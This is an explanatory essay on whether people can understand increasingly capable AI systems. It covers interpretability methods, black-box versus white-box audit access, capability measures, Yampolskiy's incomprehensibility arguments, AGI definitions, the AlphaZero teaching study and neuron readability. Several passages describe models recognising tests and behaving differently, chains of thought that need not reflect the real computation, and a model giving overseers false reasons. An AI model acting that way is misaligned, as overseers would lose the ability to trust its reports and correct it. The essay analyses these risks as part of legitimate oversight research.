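# Whether people can keep understanding AI systems as they grow more capable, and how closed models limit outside scrutiny

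## What it means to understand an AI system

Developers train the central part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude on examples instead of writing it by hand. They can inspect every number inside it but often cannot explain why it acts as it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, lists this lack of understanding among the technical obstacles to managing the risks of AI. It also lists developers' incentives to keep important information to themselves as an institutional obstacle.

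Understanding an AI system means being able to predict what it does and explain why, well enough for the decision at hand. Decisions with higher stakes require more understanding. An official deciding whether a model may run a water utility unattended needs to understand a great deal about it, while someone asking the same model for a recipe needs to understand very little. Control is separate from understanding. It means keeping a system's behaviour within what its overseers authorise, including being able to stop it. People control many things they understand poorly, such as horses, but it is disputed whether they could do the same with a very capable AI.

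### From training to behaviour

Ordinary software does what a programmer told it to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He says his own company's products don't work this way.

Those products are neural networks. A neural network consists of a great many simple computing units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. In symbols, a typical neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

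a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is one further adjustable number, and f is a fixed function that might, for instance, turn negative totals into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Once training is over the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations differ with every question.

A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, takes in text and predicts the next word. At the start of training its weights are random, and its output is gibberish. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, they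 reward outputs that they want and penalise others. No one enters a rule about grammar or about Texas at any point. The network ends up with whatever internal patterns reduce the error, and nothing in the procedure favours patterns that a person could follow.

Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, used the same comparison when he spoke to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026. Like a gardener who chooses a plant's species, light and trellis, a developer sets the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact result.

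A person can have every number in a language model and still be unable to explain what it did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that a whole model could be written out as a single enormous mathematical function, but that the formula would be useless for explaining what the model did in a particular case. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that this is because a good explanation is much shorter than the thing it explains and carries over to new cases. The same work compares someone studying neural networks to a physicist studying the weather. A record of every air molecule over London on a given afternoon would contain the cause of the rain, but a forecaster could not use it.

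### Four kinds of understanding

Amodei gives the example of a chatbot that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". Even with a question this simple, a person who claims to understand the answer might mean any of four things.

The claim might be about how the developer made the system. An engineer who knows the network's design, training text and training procedure can say that the text contained a great deal about Texas, and that training favoured accurate continuations of it. This explains why the model is good at questions about large American cities, and gives reason to expect worse answers in languages that were scarce in the training text. It does not show whether the model reached "Austin" on this occasion by working out the state first or by repeating an association between two Texan cities that often appear together.

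People can predict what a model will do without knowing how it is designed. A tester could ask the same question about a thousand other cities and count the correct answers. If nearly all were correct, a user could sensibly rely on the model for the next one. Developers do much of their checking this way. Axios describes them as giving the model a task and watching what it does, as one would test a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which considers what neural networks contribute to science, holds that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. One practical reason to agree is that a record of past answers supports predictions only about similar cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in the world. It has also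 become more common for models to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are not a sound basis for predicting its behaviour in real use.

Explaining the mechanism means finding the parts inside the network that produced the answer and how they act on one another. Research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations is called interpretability. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are concepts that the network represents in one neuron or, if the superposition hypothesis is right, across many. Amodei reports that in the Dallas case, Anthropic's researchers found that a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin", so the model did identify the state before reaching its answer.

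Philosophers of science usually recommend testing such an explanation by altering one part and seeing what changes. If a researcher suppressed the "Texas" feature and the model no longer produced "Austin", that would be good evidence that "Texas" was a step in reaching the answer. If the model still produced "Austin", the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. Knowing the correct mechanism would also allow predictions that a tally of the model's answers would not. If a model finds the capital by first identifying the state, it should name the wrong capital for any town it places in the wrong state, and researchers could predict that error without having asked about the town. But such mechanisms take a lot of work to find. Amodei wrote that his company had traced only a small number by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

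Finally, people can read the reasons a model gives for its answer. If asked to explain itself, the chatbot might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Reasoning models produce this kind of text without being asked. They write it for their own use before they act or answer, and it is called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

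Anyone who can read can follow a model's stated reasons, but those reasons are themselves an output of the network, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation that produced the answer. The model could have written the same sentence about Texas if it had merely repeated a familiar association. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. A doctor might ask a model how probable its second-best diagnosis is, and the model will give a figure, but that figure need not bear any relation to the probability the network computed. Amodei compares questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it much. A model's monitorability is how well a reader of its chain of thought can tell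 what it is doing, including any misbehaviour. Monitorability can decline from one model to the next, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The kind of understanding a person needs depends on what is at stake. A traveller who wants to know the capital of Texas can rely on a system's good record of past answers. A mortgage lender may be legally required to explain each decision, and even an excellent record doesn't provide an explanation. An overseer who fears that a system might mislead its makers is in the hardest position, because such a system could give false reasons and behave well during tests. Knowledge of the system's internal mechanism is the obvious remedy, but it is the scarcest kind of understanding.

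### Who has the understanding

So far "a person" has meant anyone. In practice there are three groups to consider: the developer's staff, outside researchers (in universities, non-profits and government institutes), and the public together with the regulators who act for it. What each group can find out depends on its access to the system.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the terms used in most of the discussion. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so the examiner can look for mechanisms or train the model further to see what it can do. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results. These types of access match the four kinds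 of understanding fairly well. Black-box access lets an examiner predict the system's behavior and, if the developer shows them, read its stated reasons. Searching for a mechanism requires white-box access, and knowledge of how the developer made the system comes mostly from outside-the-box material. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even generous white-box access typically leaves out the training data. It also defends black-box testing as the minimum that any auditor should have, arguing that such testing yields evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it.

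A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and examine, though often without the training data. The most capable models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues examine how this limits outside scientists. For example, an outsider who asks a closed chatbot the Dallas question and gets "Austin" cannot tell whether the answer came from the language model or a web search, because the service may combine several components and hidden instructions. The outsider also cannot be sure that the service will use the same model tomorrow. On one test of recognising prime numbers, performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can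 repeat the work on them. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough for showing that a certain feat is possible but is useless for research into mechanisms, for which an open-weight model is only sometimes sufficient. Their argument applies to outsiders who use the ordinary service; a company can give selected outsiders more access.

A developer's staff have every kind of access to its models, but they do not necessarily understand them fully. Axios reports that each of the leading laboratories has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, wrote in September 2026 that auditing them was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. The public and regulators have the least access. In the United States, they learn of worrying behaviour largely when a company decides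 to report it.

People can fail to understand an AI system in two ways. Nobody may understand it, including its owner, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues is unavoidable for sufficiently advanced AI. Or the owner may understand it while everyone else does not. These problems need largely different remedies. Publishing the weights would give outsiders the same access as the staff, but it would not help either group much if nobody can interpret them. If the staff can already interpret the weights, further progress in interpretability inside the company would not help outsiders who cannot see them.

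An episode in autumn 2026 comes close to the second loss. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to judge how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI). The redacted material concerned the pace of Anthropic's research more than the workings of any one model, but readers still had to take METR's judgement on trust. They could not run their own tests either, because the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to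 speed up its own development?* explains. Anthropic used them only in-house, which is called internal deployment.

### How fast capability has risen

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert an hour. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

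That is a factor of 180 in three years, though the figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. METR's range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. GPT-4 started within that easier range, so some of the 180-fold rise took relatively little improvement.

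Measurements from late 2026 show AI systems still getting better at research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's own figures about its staff's work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports fast improvement in the skills AI research requires. But the gains are uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

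METR's update adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If a model solves most of the tasks in a test, the test cannot show the upper limit of what the model can do. This makes models harder to understand for anyone with only black-box access, who relies mainly on such tests to predict a model's behavior.

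## Can general intelligence be defined by whether humans can comprehend it?

Better tests and interpretability methods might eventually remove some of the difficulties of understanding AI, but Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, thinks that others are permanent. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that sufficiently advanced AI will make decisions that no person can ever fully understand. If he is right, the limit of human comprehension might seem a good way to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

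### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions made by an intelligent system" that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility, which concerns people's abilities rather than the AI's, as the impossibility of any human "completely understanding any 100%-accurate explanation" of certain decisions. He mainly has in mind a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted fields, and he accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is both explainable and comprehensible.

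He gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. If the system reports all hundred, along with the network's weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important, the explanation is easy to follow but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

### Finite minds and compression

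One argument for the thesis uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other minds could have far more. The human mind would then have too few states to match a different one to each state of the larger mind. Yampolskiy concludes that no human could fully understand such a mind.

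This argument works if understanding a system means having a separate mental state for each of its states, but people rarely understand anything that way. By most estimates of the brain's capacity, the disks in a large data centre can be in more states than a human brain can. Its engineers still understand how it stores files, because the same few rules cover every block of data. The argument would also imply that people can't understand one another, since nobody could hold a complete copy of another person's mind and still have room for their own thoughts. Yet people understand one another well enough to marry and do business.

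A second version treats explanation as lossless compression, as when a computer shrinks a file and later restores it exactly. To be useful, an explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shrink every file. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N binary digits, and the number of shorter strings is only

2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

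so at least one string of length N has no shorter version of its own. In fact most strings barely compress at all. Any given method can shorten fewer than 1 in 500 of them by ten digits or more.

Those odds apply to strings chosen at random, however, and a trained network is not a random string. Training works because the data contain regularities, and a network does well by capturing them. The counting argument shows that some conceivable decisions have no shorter explanation, but not that real systems will make such decisions, or how often.

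Yampolskiy anticipates the proposal that an AI make only decisions it can explain. He objects that these would not always be the best decisions, and that making worse ones could have its own safety consequences. How serious this is depends on how much the restriction would reduce performance, which he does not estimate. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate diagnosis if its doctors could check it.

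Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If decisions correspond to conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this correspondence need not preserve meaning, and it fails when an explanation is an account of how a program reached its answer. Once a program has finished running, the record of its steps proves that it produced that answer. Because of Gödel's theorem, it might be impossible to prove that the answer was right, but people could still establish how the program reached it.

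### The gap in intelligence

Yampolskiy also compares people to small children, whose parents say that a stork brings babies when they don't want to explain reproduction. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult to be wider than the gap between a physicist and a four-year-old. He predicts that people won't be able to follow ideas that require an IQ above 250, since no one has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, so the lack of scores above 250 reflects how testers construct the scale and how many people there are to rank. It isn't evidence about which ideas people can follow.

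People also don't need to hold a whole explanation in their heads at once. Yampolskiy contrasts the seven or so items in human short-term memory with a machine that could remember a trillion, though he concedes that this limit is practical and that people with infinite time would not face it. Mathematicians work around their limits with paper, colleagues and computers, but such tools may extend what people can verify further than what they can understand. The first proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases. Few mathematicians now doubt the result, but it is debatable whether the proof helped anyone see why it is true.

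The comparison with children is more persuasive as a warning about deception. A parent can satisfy a child by saying that storks bring babies, and an AI that knew its users well could satisfy them with a false explanation suited to their level. This could happen well below any upper limit of human intelligence, because people can believe a convincing lie even when they could have understood the truth.

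### Charlesworth's theorem

The most rigorous result Yampolskiy cites is the Comprehensibility Theorem of Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond. It concerns halting problems, the task of deciding whether a given program will stop or run forever. Many mathematical questions can be written as halting problems. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one will run forever if and only if the theorem is true.

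Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent, A, and a program, S, that tries to solve halting problems. By the theorem, if A can prove certain facts about when S is right and wrong, then A can also prove that A solves a halting problem that S does not.

The proof uses a mechanical method for building, for any such S, a second program S′. S′ halts if S answers that it runs forever. If S answers that S′ halts, or never answers, S′ runs forever. S therefore never gives the right answer about S′. An agent that can prove which of these cases occurs can prove the right answer in a few more steps, and so solves a problem that S cannot.

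The agent may be a person, a robot, or a group of people with a computer. Its proofs about S must be correct and given in what Charlesworth calls an adequate formal system, but he does not assume that the agent is infallible. Earlier attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's results to the mind did make that assumption. An adequate formal system contains ordinary arithmetic, proves no false statement of arithmetic, and has axioms that include an infinite set of true formulas about programs like S and S′. The agent must also be able to prove, for every possible program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it.

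The theorem implies that if S can solve every halting problem that A can, then A cannot have this complete deductive knowledge of S. Charlesworth extends the result to self-knowledge by adding an assumption from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon includes being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. On that assumption, no agent, human or artificial, can fully comprehend itself in this strict sense.

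Charlesworth's theorem rules out a kind of knowledge that covers infinitely many problems, but explaining why a bank refused one loan doesn't require such knowledge. Yampolskiy's inference that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself therefore does not follow. A chess player who lacks this knowledge of her own brain can still show that her queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves, and Yampolskiy treats that kind of explanation as ideal. Charlesworth does not claim that his theorem makes human-level AI impossible.

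### Partial explanations

Yampolskiy's conclusion depends heavily on the words "completely" and "100%". He accepts that a non-trivial explanation can be "inaccurate and comprehensible", and by his standard a road map is inaccurate because it leaves out the trees. An explanation of this sort is often good enough for the decision at hand, and people can test it. The mortgage lender could check how often the two main factors alone give the same decision as the network. If they match in 97 cases out of 100, most applicants have a good enough explanation, and staff can look into the other three.

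He answers that there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it. That is true when the overseer suspects the system of deception, because the few cases the simplified explanation gets wrong might be the ones that matter. A 97% match would then provide little reassurance. Partial explanations escape the impossibility argument, but they are safest where nobody, including the system, gains by hiding the exceptions.

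### What the usual definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale that grades a system by how well it performs and whether it does so on narrow tasks or a wide range of them. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and a "superhuman" one would outperform everybody. The researchers deliberately left out how a system achieves its results.

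*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, instead requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, assessed in ten areas of ability, such as mathematics and long-term memory. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on learning rather than existing skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this measure, a program that mastered a thousand games through enormous practice could be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new one in five minutes.

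None of the four definitions mentions whether people can comprehend the system. All four use people as a standard, either for how well a system should perform or for which tasks are worth testing. Yampolskiy (2020) objects in *Human ≠ AGI* that this confuses human-level ability with generality.

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) distinguishes human-level intelligence from general intelligence. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. Its makers point out that most people can't either. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and people fall short of that. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if someone reconnected them in a random order, even in infancy, the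 brain would never learn to see as well, although it received the same information. Machines, meanwhile, can already predict whether a person smokes from a photograph of their retina.

Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI would be less capable than AGI, and that AGI would be the same as superintelligence. His examples show that human level and generality are different properties. But his definition is hard to apply because nobody can list everything that every possible agent might learn, and perhaps no machine could learn it all. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, which is easier to test.

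### Drawing the line at comprehension

If AGI is the same as superintelligence, and people cannot fully comprehend a superintelligence, then people cannot fully comprehend AGI. But it would be a mistake to define general intelligence as whatever humans cannot fully comprehend, because a system could be incomprehensible without being generally intelligent. Yampolskiy does not define general intelligence that way.

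The definition depends on who is trying to understand the system and what help they have. A chess grandmaster may follow a plan that baffles a beginner, and a researcher with interpretability software may find a mechanism that neither player could see unaided. If the best-equipped expert sets the standard, a new research tool could mean that a system no longer counts as generally intelligent, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

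Systems also become opaque long before they become general. By 2023, researchers had found good explanations for well under 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that nobody considers generally intelligent. A chess program can choose moves that the world's best players struggle to explain and still be unable to do anything else. And if engineers one day built a general system whose workings they could follow, it would not count as general under this definition.

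The definition does identify something that matters for safety. People who cannot explain a system's decisions have trouble debugging it or finding the cause of an accident. Yampolskiy warns that if they get used to accepting its answers anyway, they won't be able to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative. These problems don't require generality. As he also notes, an AI could be dangerous by surpassing people in a few strategic fields. Developers would do better to track comprehension separately from generality, and to treat a loss of comprehension as a warning even in a narrow system.

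### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn concepts that so far only a machine has learned. The best evidence so far comes from AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play chess far better than any human by having it play against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (published in the journal PNAS in 2025), looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

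The team began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the network's activations, and searched for a v that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. This means that the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the possible directions they favoured those that involved few activations.

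They then filtered the candidates, using one filter to test whether each concept was teachable. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether this student chose the teacher's moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Another filter removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both.

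Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
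|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Teaching did not work for another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed it in a later one.

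These are encouraging results from a very small experiment. Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to one more puzzle solved. Across all four players, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Many of the candidates rejected during filtering were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been the ones that people would find hardest to learn.

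The experiment therefore doesn't refute Yampolskiy, who claims only that certain decisions are beyond human understanding. The grandmasters learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves and, judging by their comments, understood the purpose of several plans. They did not learn how the network computes them. The study suggests that humans may be able to learn an idea no human has had, at least if they are among the best players in the world and have good examples to study. It also shows that whether humans can comprehend a system's ideas is a poor guide to how general the system is, since the program these ideas came from could only play board games.

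### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he believed the model qualified as AGI. OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, and days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements muddy the debate and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI.

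Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removes that memory to compare models from different companies fairly. With that memory, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, praised how efficiently the model learned, but said the result did not prove Astra was AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

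Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. Its quick learning is impressive under Chollet's definition, at least within such games. The evidence is more mixed under OpenAI's charter, which uses paid work as the test. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Astra clearly fails Yampolskiy's requirement that a general agent be able to learn anything any other agent can. A definition based on whether a system exceeds human comprehension would probably include Astra, but it would also include GPT-2 XL.

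Brockman and Marcus could agree on all of these scores and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, which makes the term a poor trigger for safety measures. When OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, it relied on a narrower standard, the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model crosses that threshold if it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI could apply this standard without deciding whether Astra was generally intelligent.

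## The 2026 dispute over whether neural networks can be read

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's ideas in patterns across many activations rather than in single neurons. Most interpretability researchers have worked that way in recent years, because single neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that develops tools for examining and editing AI models, and he had helped establish the view he now rejects. If he is right, anyone with white-box access to a model could study its mechanisms much more directly. That would be especially good news for those who, like Amodei, think control of powerful AI depends on interpretability.

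### Why neurons looked unreadable

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, had a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, or having several meanings. They make a model's mechanisms harder to explain, because when the cat-and-car neuron is active, an observer can't tell whether the model has detected a cat or a car.

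The leading explanation was superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model needs far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. One can picture the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and each concept as an arrow from the centre, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by how far the point lies along that concept's arrow.

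Suppose that the arrows for "dog", "apple" and "heart" are next to one another, in that order. If only a dog is present, at strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1. The reading for each neighbouring concept is cos 72°, or about 0.31, and for the other two it is cos 144°, or about −0.81. If the next layer ignores any reading up to 0.31, it detects the dog and nothing else. But if a dog and a heart are present together, the readings add up:

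dog: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

heart: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

apple: 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62

The network now misses the dog and the heart and detects an apple that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well only if overlapping concepts rarely occur together. Having more neurons makes superposition much easier, because there is room for a great many arrows that barely overlap.

The hypothesis was discouraging for anyone who wanted to read neurons. A network could pack its concepts in many ways that worked about equally well, so chance would largely determine which concepts shared a neuron. Researchers would have to undo the packing before they could study anything else.

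However, polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished polysemanticity, an observation about what neurons respond to, from superposition, one possible explanation for it. One apparent example of superposition was a toy network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

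### Separating the features with a second model

The usual tool for undoing the packing is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record what one layer does. Each word (or piece of a word) produces a list of activations, a. The autoencoder converts it into a longer list, f, with one entry for each candidate feature:

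f = ReLU(Wa + b)

W and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activity across the neurons that belongs to feature i, and c is a fixed starting pattern. With the length of each dᵢ held constant, training makes the following total as small as possible:

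‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term pushes the autoencoder to describe each word with a few features; without it, the autoencoder could reproduce the activations in any number of meaningless ways. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn five features, one for each arrow, so an observer would see "dog" instead of only a pair of numbers.

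A person or another AI then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The label is a guess until someone tests it, for instance by turning the feature up and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

Circuit tracing also maps the connections between features. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and discard the weak contributions. The remaining connections form a diagram of how the model may have reached its answer. Researchers test the diagram by suppressing features in the original model. Anthropic's account of the Dallas question, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", is one such diagram.

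Researchers who use these methods study an imperfect copy of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early optimism of 2023 faded over the next two years. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might also respond to awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. When researchers used the features for practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

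### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron and, after a few seconds, decided that they had a V shape in common. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. "Pointed shape" is a better label than "cat or car" because it accounts for these cases and can be used to predict how the neuron will respond to untested pictures.

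The other standard piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. This would require a later neuron to read the combination, and Cammarata now says that none does. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

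His retraining experiment is more persuasive than either rereading. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. In the retrained model, between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, a change that added no neurons should not have fixed the problem.

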